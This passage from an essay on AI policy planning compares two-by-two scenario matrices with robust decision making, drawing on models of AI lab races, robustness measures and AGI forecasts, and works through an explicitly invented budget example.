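*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with different equations. Its two firms can change speed at any moment, whereas Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole race. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without government orders because each knows the other would respond if it sped up.

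The two models differ on how firms react to better safety research. In Gan's model, labs race harder, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the safety gained. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. A government that used only one model would get a confident answer to an open question, so a study should run both and treat the choice of model as another uncertain factor.

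Fudenberg and Koh also find that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the same firms in the same conditions could do either. RDM needs one result for each run, so the analyst would have to add a factor for which of the two happens, and perhaps an option that makes restraint more likely. Transparency might be such an option, since restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

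Between them, the models cover the five options in the budget unevenly.

| Option | Closest model | Main missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Gan | How much faster a given sum makes safety research |
| Diplomats and inspectors | Gan | Cheating, and countries that don't sign |
| Testing AI models | Fudenberg and Koh | How much sooner testing would reveal a hidden capability |
| Help for workers | *GATE* | How a particular scheme changes who finds work |
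| Cyber defence | None of these | Everything between the spending and the losses |

### Has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a computed RDM study of an AI policy, though proposals have existed for several years. Some advocates want agent-based models, in which simulated governments, companies, campaign groups and users interact, each with their own goals and rules. Others want one free model that policy institutes could adapt to their own plans, or a consultancy that would adapt it for them. In 2026, advocates were still describing computational exploratory modelling as a gap in AI governance.

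*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests RDM as one way for governments to choose which capabilities to build for AI crises, but doesn't run it. Governments would write a broad set of crisis scenarios and list the capabilities each one would require. The full list would be far more than they could afford, so they would favour capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that give cheap protection against the worst ones. This narrower task may be easier than modelling the whole AI race, because a planner can estimate how many staff an emergency team needs without knowing when AI will surpass human scientists.

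### Does a poor model do more harm than good?

A sceptic would say that exploring a bad model a thousand times only makes it look scientific. Gan reports that compulsory safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe to 53.6%, and a minister who sees that figure may mistake it for a measurement. The problem gets worse when colleagues repeat the figure without its assumptions.

The usual reply, following Bankes, is that exploration needs a range of plausible models, none of which has to be right. For example, in climate research, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) considers many structures for the models that link the economy and the climate. The researchers found the best policy for each structure, averaging over its uncertain parameters, then ranked the policies by their largest regret across all the structures. Allowing for disagreement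 between models led to faster emissions cuts.

The reply is right in principle, but there aren't yet enough independent models of AI to make it convincing. METR's model is a simplification of the AI Futures Model. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's milestones, its 18 months and its 75%. *GATE* estimates the computing power that human-level AI needs in the same way as Davidson's model. An analyst could run all of these and find that they agree because they share the same few guesses. Fudenberg and Koh's model would add more variety than running Gan's with different values.

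For now, the safest way to use these models is to look for cases where the ranking of policies changes from one model to another. If safety research does better than a treaty under one set of equations and worse under another, the government has learned which disagreement it most needs to resolve, and it can ignore the percentages. If one policy does best in every model, the analyst should check whether the models include any way for it to do worse than the others.

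### Time, skill and shared mistakes

Building a model doesn't have to take long. METR's took about 15 hours, although its author, Thomas Kwa, had already studied the larger model closely. A government would also need people who understand its budget, people who can write the code, and someone to get both groups to agree on what counts as failure, and small policy institutes may not have the staff for this.

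If several institutes adapted one shared model, they would split its cost, but any danger its designers left out would probably be missing from every plan. When institutes work separately, one of them may happen to prepare for a danger the others missed.

Language models are making it easier to write separate simulation models. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested a more general procedure, in which ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turned a plain description of a problem into a program for the EMA Workbench. ChatGPT listed the parts of the model, described the problem from the viewpoints of different groups, combined these descriptions into one model and wrote the code, while the researchers checked each stage. They tried the procedure on lake pollution and on a wind-power company's bids in an electricity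 market.

The results were good after corrections. One version of the lake program looked for an uncertain factor in the list of fixed values, miscalculated the pollution level at which damage becomes irreversible, and drew natural pollution from the wrong distribution. The electricity program mishandled bids at the market price. At the first stage, a vague description of the electricity market needed about 4.5 rounds of correction on average, compared with 0.8 for a full description.

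Newer language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but both test problems had an accepted answer to check against, and the lake problem has a standard program. Nobody has a standard program for a race between AI labs, so an error in the equations could be mistaken for a finding. Institutes that asked the same language model to suggest the important factors might also all omit the same ones, as they would if they shared one program. Two teams could guard against this by building their models separately, from their own lists of factors, and comparing results only at the end.

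## Robustness measures and the use of probabilities

Whichever model of AI an analyst uses, the runs produce a table of results with one row for each portfolio and one column for each future. A government can adopt only one portfolio, so someone has to turn each row into a score. Common scoring methods can rank different portfolios first.

In the formulas below, L(x, s) is the loss from option x in future s, and n is the number of futures. Lower scores are better, except for satisficing, where higher scores are better.

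| Measure | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | max over s of L(x, s) | The largest loss the option suffers in any future |
| Minimax regret | max over s of [L(x, s) − min over y of L(y, s)] | The furthest the option ever falls behind the best option on the list |
| Satisficing | (number of futures where L(x, s) ≤ T) ÷ n | The share of futures in which the loss stays within a limit, T |
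| Equal-weight average | (1/n) × Σ L(x, s) | The average loss if every future counts the same |
| Expected value | Σ p(s) × L(x, s) | The average loss if each future counts in proportion to its probability, p(s) |

The invented losses for the £1 billion AI budget, in billions of pounds, show how much the measures can differ. The satisficing limit here is £105 billion, and the expected value uses the sceptical adviser's estimate of a 2% chance of a jump in AI abilities.

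| Portfolio | Gradual progress | Sudden jump | Worst case | Largest regret | Futures within limit | Equal-weight average | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly help for workers | 10 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 105 | 13.8 |
| Mostly safety research and cyber defence | 20 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100% | 60 | 21.6 |
| An even split | 14 | 108 | 108 | 8 | 50% | 61 | 15.9 |

The safety-heavy portfolio ranks first on the worst-case, satisficing and average measures. The even split has the smallest regret, and the worker-heavy portfolio has the best expected value.

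### Attitudes to risk

Planning for the worst case means assuming that everything will go as badly as it can. Minimax regret guards against preparing too much as well as too little, and the even split ranks best by this measure because it wastes less money if progress is gradual.

Satisficing can favour cautious or risky portfolios, depending on the limit. With a limit of £15 billion instead of £105 billion, the safety-heavy portfolio passes in neither future and the other two pass in one each. Satisficing also treats a loss of £106 billion the same as a loss of £10 trillion, because both exceed the limit. That is reasonable for a welfare budget, which either lasts the year or runs out, but it is a poor way to compare outcomes that differ in the number of deaths.

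The equal-weight average and expected value are risk-neutral, because a loss of £100 billion in one future cancels a gain of £100 billion in another equally likely one. Economists often take the expected value of "utility" instead of pounds, using a scale on which very large losses count more than in proportion to their size. This lets a government be cautious and still use probabilities.

In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues rate eleven measures by how risk-averse they are and give both worst case and minimax regret the top score, though they admit their ratings are subjective. Cai (2025), in a review of climate economics titled *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, considers the worst case often too conservative and minimax regret less so. McPhail and colleagues look at which futures enter the calculation, and both measures use only one extreme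 future for each option. Cai looks at the resulting decisions, which are probably what a minister would care about.

### How often the measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues broke every measure into three choices: what to record in each future (the raw result, the regret, or a pass or fail), which futures to count, and how to combine them. They compared the measures on three water problems: supply for southern Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary stretch of the Rhine. For each pair of measures, they counted how often both ranked two options the same way.

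The equal-weight average and minimax regret agreed on 89% to 100% of the pairs of options in every case. This is reassuring because the average uses all the futures, while minimax regret uses only the worst regret. How a measure combines futures mattered most. In Adelaide, measures based on the peakedness of the distribution of results agreed with some of the others on as few as 8% of the pairs.

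The worst-case measure also did badly in Adelaide, where it agreed with minimax regret on only 46% of the pairs. Many of the 72 plans failed to meet demand in every year of their worst scenario, so they tied on that measure.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If the model includes a future in which every portfolio ends in human extinction, all portfolios have the same worst case, so a worst-case measure can't rank them. That future doesn't help minimax regret rank them either, because every portfolio has zero regret in it. An analyst should look for such futures before calculating any scores, and ask whether a new option could improve the outcome in them.

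McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by the kind of decision. Satisficing suits a hard requirement, such as a city's need for water, and regret suits a planner who worries about building too much. They would give more weight to extreme futures when the consequences of failure are more severe. For the AI budget, this probably means using a limit for welfare spending, the worst case for deaths, and regret for the money.

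The choice of robustness measure can shift a policy's timing by decades. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* combines five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world can start removing more carbon than it emits, and five estimates of the damage from warming, giving 100 model structures. It tests the best policy for each structure in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret stops net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, with equal weight on every structure, takes nearly thirty years longer.

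The gap arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming stays between 1.8°C and 2.6°C in all 100 structures, whereas some of the other policies allow as much as 5°C.

AI policy could be lopsided in the same way, if preparing too little for a jump does far more harm than preparing too much. The regret calculation can't establish that, because its result depends on the losses someone puts in the table.

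### The case for putting odds on everything

The American statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in a 1951 paper. In 1954 he gave the best-known argument for using probabilities, proving that people whose choices follow a few consistency rules act as though they had assigned a probability to every possible future and chosen the option with the highest expected utility. One of the rules is that if you would prefer A to B knowing it will rain, and would also prefer A knowing it won't, you should prefer A when you don't know.

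On this view, a minister who refuses to discuss odds still makes choices that imply them. With the losses in the table, the worker-heavy portfolio has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of a jump is below about 4%. A minister who chooses it is acting as though the chance were that low, and would do better to say so, so that others could challenge the figure.

Sampling futures evenly also implicitly assigns them odds. Suppose the group divides gradual progress into three futures, with slow, medium and brisk AI progress, and the losses are the same in each. Gradual progress now has three quarters of the weight instead of half, although the group has no new evidence. The equal-weight average loss falls to 37.5 for the even split and 40 for the safety-heavy portfolio, so the even split now ranks first. Satisficing has the same problem because it counts futures.

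The worst case and regret avoid this, but regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes spending the whole budget on safety research, which would lose £60 billion if progress is gradual and £95 billion if abilities jump. Its largest regret is £50 billion, so nobody would choose it on that measure. But it lowers the smallest available loss in a jump from £100 billion to £95 billion, which raises the even split's largest regret from £8 billion to £13 billion, while the safety-heavy portfolio's stays at £10 billion. The safety-heavy portfolio now has the smallest largest regret because of an option that the government has rejected.

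In the climate study, the researchers report that ranking policies by average regret instead of maximum regret gave nearly the same path until 2050, and they conclude that the form of regret makes little difference. But the best result in each structure does not depend on the policy being judged, so the policy with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare. The equal-weight policy has the highest average welfare by design, and the researchers left it off their list of 100. If they had included it, it should have come first on average regret, and the results under the two forms of regret would then have differed by almost thirty years.

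### The case against disputed odds

The other side mainly objects that a single set of odds hides the disagreement the decision maker most needs to know about. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, argue that standard methods such as expected utility can't evaluate climate policies effectively because studies rarely agree on the distribution of possible outcomes. For the AI budget, an official could average the advisers' 2% and 50% chances of a jump to get 26%, a figure neither adviser believes. A minister who sees only the 26% will probably trust it too much, and won't know to ask why the advisers are so far apart.

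Savage's rules are also open to question. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. No estimate of the second urn's proportions can justify this, because if red is less likely than black there, betting on black is better than betting on the first urn. Economists still dispute whether these people are making a mistake or sensibly avoiding unknown odds. If they are being sensible, a government may reasonably give up something to avoid depending on a probability that nobody can check.

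The two camps are closer in practice than in their arguments. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. This definition requires probabilities, because expected performance can't be calculated without them.

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared expected utility, precautionary and robust methods on a simulated lake whose water suddenly turns bad once pollution passes an unknown level. The methods gave similar results, but Lempert and Collins preferred the robust strategies where there was deep uncertainty about a possible catastrophe.

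### Asking for the odds last

Advocates of probabilities are right that everyone has to weight the futures, but the weights don't have to come first. An analyst can evaluate each option in each future, then work out which probabilities would make each option best. If p is the chance of a jump, the expected losses are 10 + 190p for the worker-heavy portfolio, 14 + 94p for the even split and 20 + 80p for the safety-heavy one. The best choice changes at the values of p where the two lowest losses are equal.

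| Chance of a jump | Portfolio with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 4.2% | Mostly help for workers |
| 4.2% to 42.9% | An even split |
| Above 42.9% | Mostly safety research and cyber defence |

An adviser who puts the probability of a jump at 10% and one who puts it at 35% don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would choose the same portfolio. The advisers at 2% and 50% still disagree, but each now has an easier question to answer. The sceptic, for example, has to judge whether a jump is less likely than one in 24, rather than defend 2% against 3%.

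The thresholds also show which losses are worth checking. If the worker-heavy portfolio would lose £400 billion in a jump instead of £200 billion, the lower threshold falls from 4.2% to about 1.4%, and the sceptic should prefer the even split without changing any probabilities.

This gets harder when several factors are in dispute, because there is no longer a single threshold. One option is to ask how likely a single discovered scenario is, as RAND did for the Californian water agency. The method doesn't always give a clear answer, and it didn't there, but it does show when the odds are too close to the threshold to rely on.

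Analysts can also use probabilities for some factors and not for others. The climate researchers averaged over uncertain parameters within each model structure, with distributions from published studies, and used regret only to choose between structures. Someone planning for advanced AI could assign probabilities to next year's growth in computing power, which has a long record, but not to whether AI companies will race.

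### How far to trust AI forecasts

The probabilities used in AI policy usually come from forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate six kinds of evidence about when AGI might arrive. They use the term mainly for AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

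| Evidence | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters aren't a representative group |
| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break when methods change |
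| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and great sensitivity to the inputs |
| Effects on the economy | Low | Researchers in different fields don't agree |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, and Sarma and colleagues say they don't measure accuracy. Even so, "high" seems generous for two of them. The review notes that the companies investing most also make the boldest forecasts, and may be spending for fear of falling behind. Forecasts that move earlier together are also weaker evidence when the models behind them share assumptions.

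The low rating for dates is easier to accept. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Much of that 69-year gap came from the wording of the question. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Sarma and colleagues add that independent teams haven't systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, and that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to learn from.

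Experts disagree widely even about much narrower milestones. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

The review's dates end in early 2026, when the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033, down from about 2070 in 2020. Some of the latest forecasts are earlier, but they still differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 imply that AI will fully automate coding, a milestone on the way to AGI, by about the spring of 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers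 debate what we should do next*, which Patel also published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to choose the best policy for one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be terrible, and the review recommends treating short AI timelines the same way. This is good advice about which scenarios to include, but it helps less with dividing £1 billion, because a government with ten alarming scenarios and money for three needs some idea of which are more likely.

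Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that counts as a jump, its probability is well within the 4.2% to 42.9% range, so somebody who expects full automation in 2040 should still prefer the even split to the worker-heavy portfolio. A median date alone would not have shown this. Although the losses are invented, it is still useful to ask forecasters how likely a jump is during the period the budget covers.

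Sarma and colleagues would go further and ask conditional questions. A government can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether its spending would change that chance. Asking forecasters for the odds with and without £200 million of safety research would be more useful, although the answers would probably be even less reliable than the dates.

### Odds in a four-box matrix

Planners who use a two-by-two matrix usually don't assign probabilities to the four scenarios. The standard sets of climate scenarios have no probabilities either, and Cai says this limits their use in decisions about risk. When planners add up an option's scores across the four scenarios, they give each one a weight of 25% by default. Looking for policies that are acceptable in every scenario avoids the weights, but this is satisficing with four futures, and the result depends on what the group counts as acceptable.

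Planners can ask the threshold question here too. In the AI budget matrix, the group scored cyber defence 3 in both Breakneck and Standoff, where states are rivals, and scored diplomats and inspectors 0 and 1 respectively. In Convoy and Long Haul, where states agree on limits, diplomats and inspectors scored one point more than cyber defence. If rivalry is certain to come with fast progress, cyber defence has the higher expected score whenever the chance of rivalry is above 25%. If rivalry is certain to come with slow progress, the threshold is 33%. The group can therefore put cyber defence first if everyone thinks the chance of rivalry is above a third, even if they can't agree whether it is 40% or 90%.

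This treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which the group never decided when it assigned the scores. Before relying on the result, the planners should ask whether diplomats, who are useless in Breakneck, are only three points worse there than cyber defence, or whether the gap is large enough to move the threshold.

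## One AI policy choice put through both methods

The loss table for the £1 billion AI budget had only two futures, too few to show how a two-by-two matrix and robust decision making (RDM) differ. The example below has three uncertain factors and is still small enough to check by hand. The example and all its numbers are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

A government has to prepare for AI that may become dangerous faster than officials can react. Three uncertain factors each run from 0 to 1. Speed (s) is how fast AI capabilities grow, rivalry (c) is how hard states compete over AI, and jump (j) is how much new capability arrives without warning. The government has three options.

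| Option | What the government does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A. Waiting | Responds when signs of danger appear | 10, plus 100 if s + j is above 1.2 |
| B. Safeguards | Builds protections now | 30 + 20c |
| C. Standby | Pays for staff and computers it can call on at short notice | 20, plus 100 if s + j is above 1.6 |

Speed and jump are added because fast progress leaves less time to react and a jump delays the start of that reaction. Standby can handle faster progress and larger jumps than waiting can, but not the most extreme cases. Safeguards always work, but they cost more when rival states bid for the same engineers and chips.

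### Two groups, two matrices

Suppose a planning group crosses speed with rivalry, the axes chosen earlier for the £1 billion budget. It sets each factor at 0.25 or 0.75 and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Nobody brings up jumps, so in every story AI improves with reasonable warning, which is equivalent to setting j at 0.25.

| Option | Slow, little rivalry | Slow, strong rivalry | Fast, little rivalry | Fast, strong rivalry |
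|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Waiting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B. Safeguards | 35 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| C. Standby | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting does best in all four scenarios. The group would probably call it a robust choice, and a minister would have no reason to doubt them.

The result depends on a value of j that nobody discussed. When j is above 0.45, waiting fails in both fast boxes. If the group had held j at its midpoint of 0.5, waiting would have lost 110 in each box, and standby would have been the best option in both.

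A second group crosses speed with jump and holds rivalry at 0.5.

| Option | Slow, with warning | Slow, sudden | Fast, with warning | Fast, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Waiting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| B. Safeguards | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C. Standby | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Standby now looks best. It never loses more than 20, and its loss is never more than 10 above that of the best option. Waiting loses slightly less than standby in three boxes but is disastrous in the fourth. The two groups could agree on every formula in the example and still give the minister opposite advice, because they chose different axes.

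The values at the ends of the axes matter too. Another group might reasonably use 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. With those values, s + j reaches 1.8 in the fast, sudden box, where standby loses 120. The average losses over the four boxes become 35 for waiting, 40 for safeguards and 45 for standby, so standby drops from first place to last. This exaggerates the danger, because one box in four now represents a kind of future that is much rarer when the computer samples all the combinations evenly.

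### Running all the futures

An RDM analysis would sample perhaps 1,000 futures spread evenly over the three factors, but here geometry gives the exact share of futures where a policy fails. If speed and jump are the two axes of a square with sides of length 1, the futures where waiting fails fill a triangle in the corner where both are high. Its two short sides are 0.8 long, so its area is 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32, or 32% of all futures. Standby fails in a triangle with short sides of 0.4, or 8% of futures.

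| s + j | Share of futures | A. Waiting | B. Safeguards | C. Standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 68% | 10 | 30 to 50 | 20 |
| Between 1.2 and 1.6 | 24% | 110 | 30 to 50 | 20 |
| Above 1.6 | 8% | 110 | 30 to 50 | 120 |

The speed and jump matrix missed some of these failures because it tests only one point, in the middle of each quarter of the map. Its fast, sudden box stands for the quarter where both factors are above 0.5. The matrix shows a loss of 20 for standby there, but standby fails in 32% of that quarter. Waiting fails in 18% of the futures in each of the two neighbouring quarters, where the matrix shows a loss of 10. Still, the matrix correctly showed that waiting is dangerous when progress is both fast and sudden, and that standby removes most of that danger.

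The full set of runs gives these scores.

| Measure | A. Waiting | B. Safeguards | C. Standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 42 | 40 | **28** |
| Worst case | 110 | **50** | 120 |
| Largest regret | 90 | **40** | 90 |
| Futures with a loss of 35 or less | 68% | 25% | **92%** |
| Futures with a loss of 50 or less | 68% | **100%** | 92% |
| Futures where the option is cheapest | **68%** | 8% | 24% |

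Each option comes first on at least one measure. Standby has the lowest average loss, which agrees with the speed and jump matrix. Safeguards are best for anyone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster. Waiting comes first only on how often it has the lowest loss. That measure ignores how badly waiting does the rest of the time, but it is a natural way for an official to judge a policy after several quiet years.

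The choice between standby and safeguards depends on the limit on acceptable losses. Losses under safeguards range from 30 to 50 depending on rivalry, so safeguards stay within the limit in more futures as it rises. Above a limit of 48.4, they do so in more futures than standby does. A government that set the limit at "about 50" without much thought would in effect have chosen safeguards too.

The worst-case row ranks waiting above standby because waiting loses 10 less in the futures where both fail. To save that 10, a government would give up the 90 that standby saves in a quarter of all futures. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object to the worst-case rule for this reason and regard regret as an improvement. In this example, the regret rule only produces a tie, at 90 each.

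They also prove that when planners set n amounts using a rule based on the largest loss or regret, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, provided the losses are mathematically well-behaved. Dividing £1 billion among five options means setting four amounts, because the fifth is whatever remains. So at most five scenarios would determine the division, even if the analyst had run 10,000. Anyone who uses such a rule should find those scenarios and check whether they are believable.

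### Describing when waiting fails

Scenario discovery would look for simple limits that describe the futures in which waiting fails. The table shows four possible sets of limits, called boxes, with each box's density (the share of futures inside it that are failures) and coverage (the share of all failures that are inside it).

| Limits | Share of all futures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
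| s and j both above 0.6 | 16% | 100% | 50% |
| s and j both above 0.5 | 25% | 92% | 72% |
| s and j both above 0.4 | 36% | 78% | 88% |
| s and j both above 0.2 | 64% | 50% | 100% |

Rivalry doesn't appear in any of them because it has no effect on whether waiting fails. An algorithm that searched all three factors would therefore identify speed and jump as the two that matter. A group that had crossed speed with rivalry would learn that speed was a good axis but rivalry was irrelevant to its preferred option.

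The same trade-off between density and coverage appears in real studies. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) describes an analysis of American research on low-carbon energy. The analysts ran an economic model with 384 combinations of assumptions about eight groups of technologies to find which combinations made a climate target very expensive.

| Technologies that fall short | Density | Coverage |
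|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 94% | 58% |

Lempert chose the version with two technologies to illustrate the scenario. That version is a reasonable compromise, but about a third of the futures it includes are not expensive, and it leaves out about a fifth of the expensive ones.

In the invented example, density and coverage trade off only because a rectangular box can't match the triangular region of failures. A single limit, s + j above 1.2, would have 100% density and 100% coverage. *Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a technique that finds such limits by rotating the whole map before searching for boxes. It should work well here because the failures have one straight, slanted edge. It does badly on shapes such as rings,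 and a single rotation can't suit a problem whose edges slant differently in different places.

ter Horst also tested six algorithms that can draw a slanted limit wherever they need one. On a model of the European Union's energy transition, the best of them produced long rules that turned out to be simple one-factor limits in disguise. Adding s + j to the list of factors by hand would work better here.

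### The odds that would settle it

To compare average losses, the government needs only the probability that s + j falls between 1.2 and 1.6, where standby works and waiting doesn't, and the probability that it goes above 1.6, where both fail. The sampled shares are not estimates of these probabilities.

Standby's loss is 10 higher than waiting's, except in the middle range, where it is 90 lower. Standby therefore has the lower expected loss if the middle range has a probability above 10%. If rivalry averages 0.5, safeguards have an average loss of 40. They then beat standby if the probability of going above 1.6 is over 20%, and they beat waiting if the probabilities of the middle range and of going above 1.6 add up to more than 30%.

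| Adviser's view | Chance of 1.2 to 1.6 | Chance above 1.6 | A. Waiting | B. Safeguards | C. Standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 2% | **17** | 40 | 22 |
| Concerned | 15% | 10% | 35 | 40 | **30** |
| Alarmed | 15% | 25% | 50 | **40** | 45 |

The concerned and alarmed advisers agree about the middle range, so they can argue only about the most extreme futures. Rivalry also matters again here. It played no part in defining the boxes, but it determines how much is lost by adopting safeguards, so the 20% threshold would be 10% with no rivalry and 30% with maximum rivalry. A group that dropped rivalry after scenario discovery would miss this effect.

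Sampling futures evenly assumes that speed and jump are unrelated. They might well go together, for example if AI that does its own research both speeds up progress and makes it harder to foresee. In the extreme case where s and j are always equal, waiting fails in 40% of futures and standby in 20%. Standby's average loss rises from 28 to 40, the same as the average loss for safeguards. A matrix group may notice such links when it writes the corner stories, but an analyst can draw thousands of futures without considering whether the factors are linked, so the run is worth repeating with them linked.

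### Adding a fourth option

Standby fails only when s + j is above 1.6, so the group could now add option D, a larger standby force that costs 25 and fails only above 1.8. Option D fails in 2% of futures, and its average loss of 27 is slightly lower than ordinary standby's. It is worth the extra 5 if the chance that s + j falls between 1.6 and 1.8 is over 5%.

The group using the speed and jump matrix would have rejected D immediately, because D costs 25 in every box and standby costs 20. The most extreme box reaches only 1.5, so the matrix doesn't show the benefit of spending the extra money.

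Adding D, whose largest regret is 95, changes the ranking of the other options, as the rejected all-safety proposal did for the AI budget. Between 1.6 and 1.8, D loses only 25 while standby loses 120, so standby's largest regret rises from 90 to 95. Waiting's largest regret stays at 90, so waiting moves ahead of standby. The largest regret for safeguards is still the lowest, at 40, so the government would make the same choice.

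The result could easily have been different. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly cheaper than all the others in at least one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can always make it win on largest regret. Suppose a supporter of standby goes back to the original three options and adds a gamble nobody would choose, which gains 50 if s + j falls between 1.2 and 1.6 and loses 120 in every other future. The largest regrets become 160 for waiting, 100 for safeguards, 90 for standby and 110 for the gamble, so standby now beats safeguards.

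This is a practical worry when the people proposing options have a stake in the result. Anderson and Zachary give the example of Britain's electricity grid operator, which used largest regret to choose each year which network projects to start. In AI policy, the proposals might come from companies hoping to sell testing services or computing power.

One of their remedies is to compare each option with the median option in each future instead of the best one, which gives an extreme proposal much less influence. In the example, standby then ranks first with or without the gamble. I would be wary of using this remedy for disasters, though, because a weakness counts for less when more options share it. Above 1.6, standby's loss of 120 counts as only 10 worse than the median, because waiting fails there as well.

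*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces the objection to a 1954 critique by the statistician Herman Chernoff and argues that it is not a good reason to abandon the rule. When one option alone has the smallest maximum regret, no other option can be at least as good in every future and better in some. In the example, that is true of safeguards, but also of waiting, standby and D, since each of those is the cheapest in at least one future. The defence shows that the rule won't pick a plainly inferior option, which is less reassuring when none of the serious options is plainly inferior.

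### If nobody thinks of jumps

The example is unfair to the group that crossed speed with rivalry, because it assumes that waiting fails when speed and jump are both high. If waiting failed when speed and rivalry were both high, that group would have had the useful matrix and the other would have been misled. The example shows how much the choice of axes matters, but not how often real groups choose the wrong ones.

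There is some evidence that scenario studies tend to leave out surprises. Lempert cites an American commission on national security that reviewed 20 scenario studies in 1999 and found that all of them extended current concerns. Another review covered 22 scenario studies, and none of those that used simulation models considered surprise.

Even with a thousand runs, RDM would have given the same bad advice as the four-box matrix if nobody had listed jumps as a factor. With j fixed at 0.25, waiting fails only when s is above 0.95, which is 5% of futures. Waiting has an average loss of 15, against 20 for standby and 40 for safeguards, and its loss stays within a limit of 35 in 95% of futures. The analyst would have seen a thin strip of failures at the highest speeds, which the matrix group did not have, and might have asked what else could cause them.

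The matrix needs much less information. The group that crossed speed with jump had to estimate 12 losses, and could have done it in an afternoon. The RDM analysis needs a formula for each option, including the points at which waiting and standby fail, which a real government wouldn't know. But the analyst can check how far off those points could be before the comparison between options changes. The analyst assumed that standby fails at 1.6. With the other numbers unchanged, standby has a lower average loss than safeguards as long as its failure point is above about 1.37.

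The size of the loss is a more serious gap. Standby's average loss is 20 plus 8% of the loss from a failure, so if a failure causes a loss of 250 instead of 100, standby and safeguards both average 40. Above 250, safeguards are better. For a disaster that could kill millions of people, no one can say with any confidence whether the loss would be above or below 250.

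## Tail risks and sudden changes

*The Future Shocks*, a 2005 article by Philip van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, examined how often real planners overlook sudden changes. It is the review of 22 scenario studies that Lempert cites, and it found that none of the studies with a simulation model considered surprise.

Twenty-two studies is a small sample, and deciding whether a story contains a discontinuity takes judgement. Even so, the result should worry supporters of RDM more than supporters of the matrix. Modellers usually fit their equations to past data, so their models extend past trends smoothly, whereas a story writer can add a coup or a crash in one sentence. Planners of the time had plenty of reason to think about shocks. *Writing on the Wall*, van Notten's 2005 doctoral thesis, treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the symbol of a general feeling of discontinuity.

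### Why scenario groups lose the extremes

Groups that write scenarios check whether each story is plausible and consistent. This keeps out nonsense, but people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what they have seen, and a catastrophe is usually unlike any of it. In their study of how professional futurists handle their own doubts, van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2006) describe futurists anchoring on experience and making uncertain claims look solid. They suggest this can lead to "certainification", where a doubt turns into an apparent certainty.

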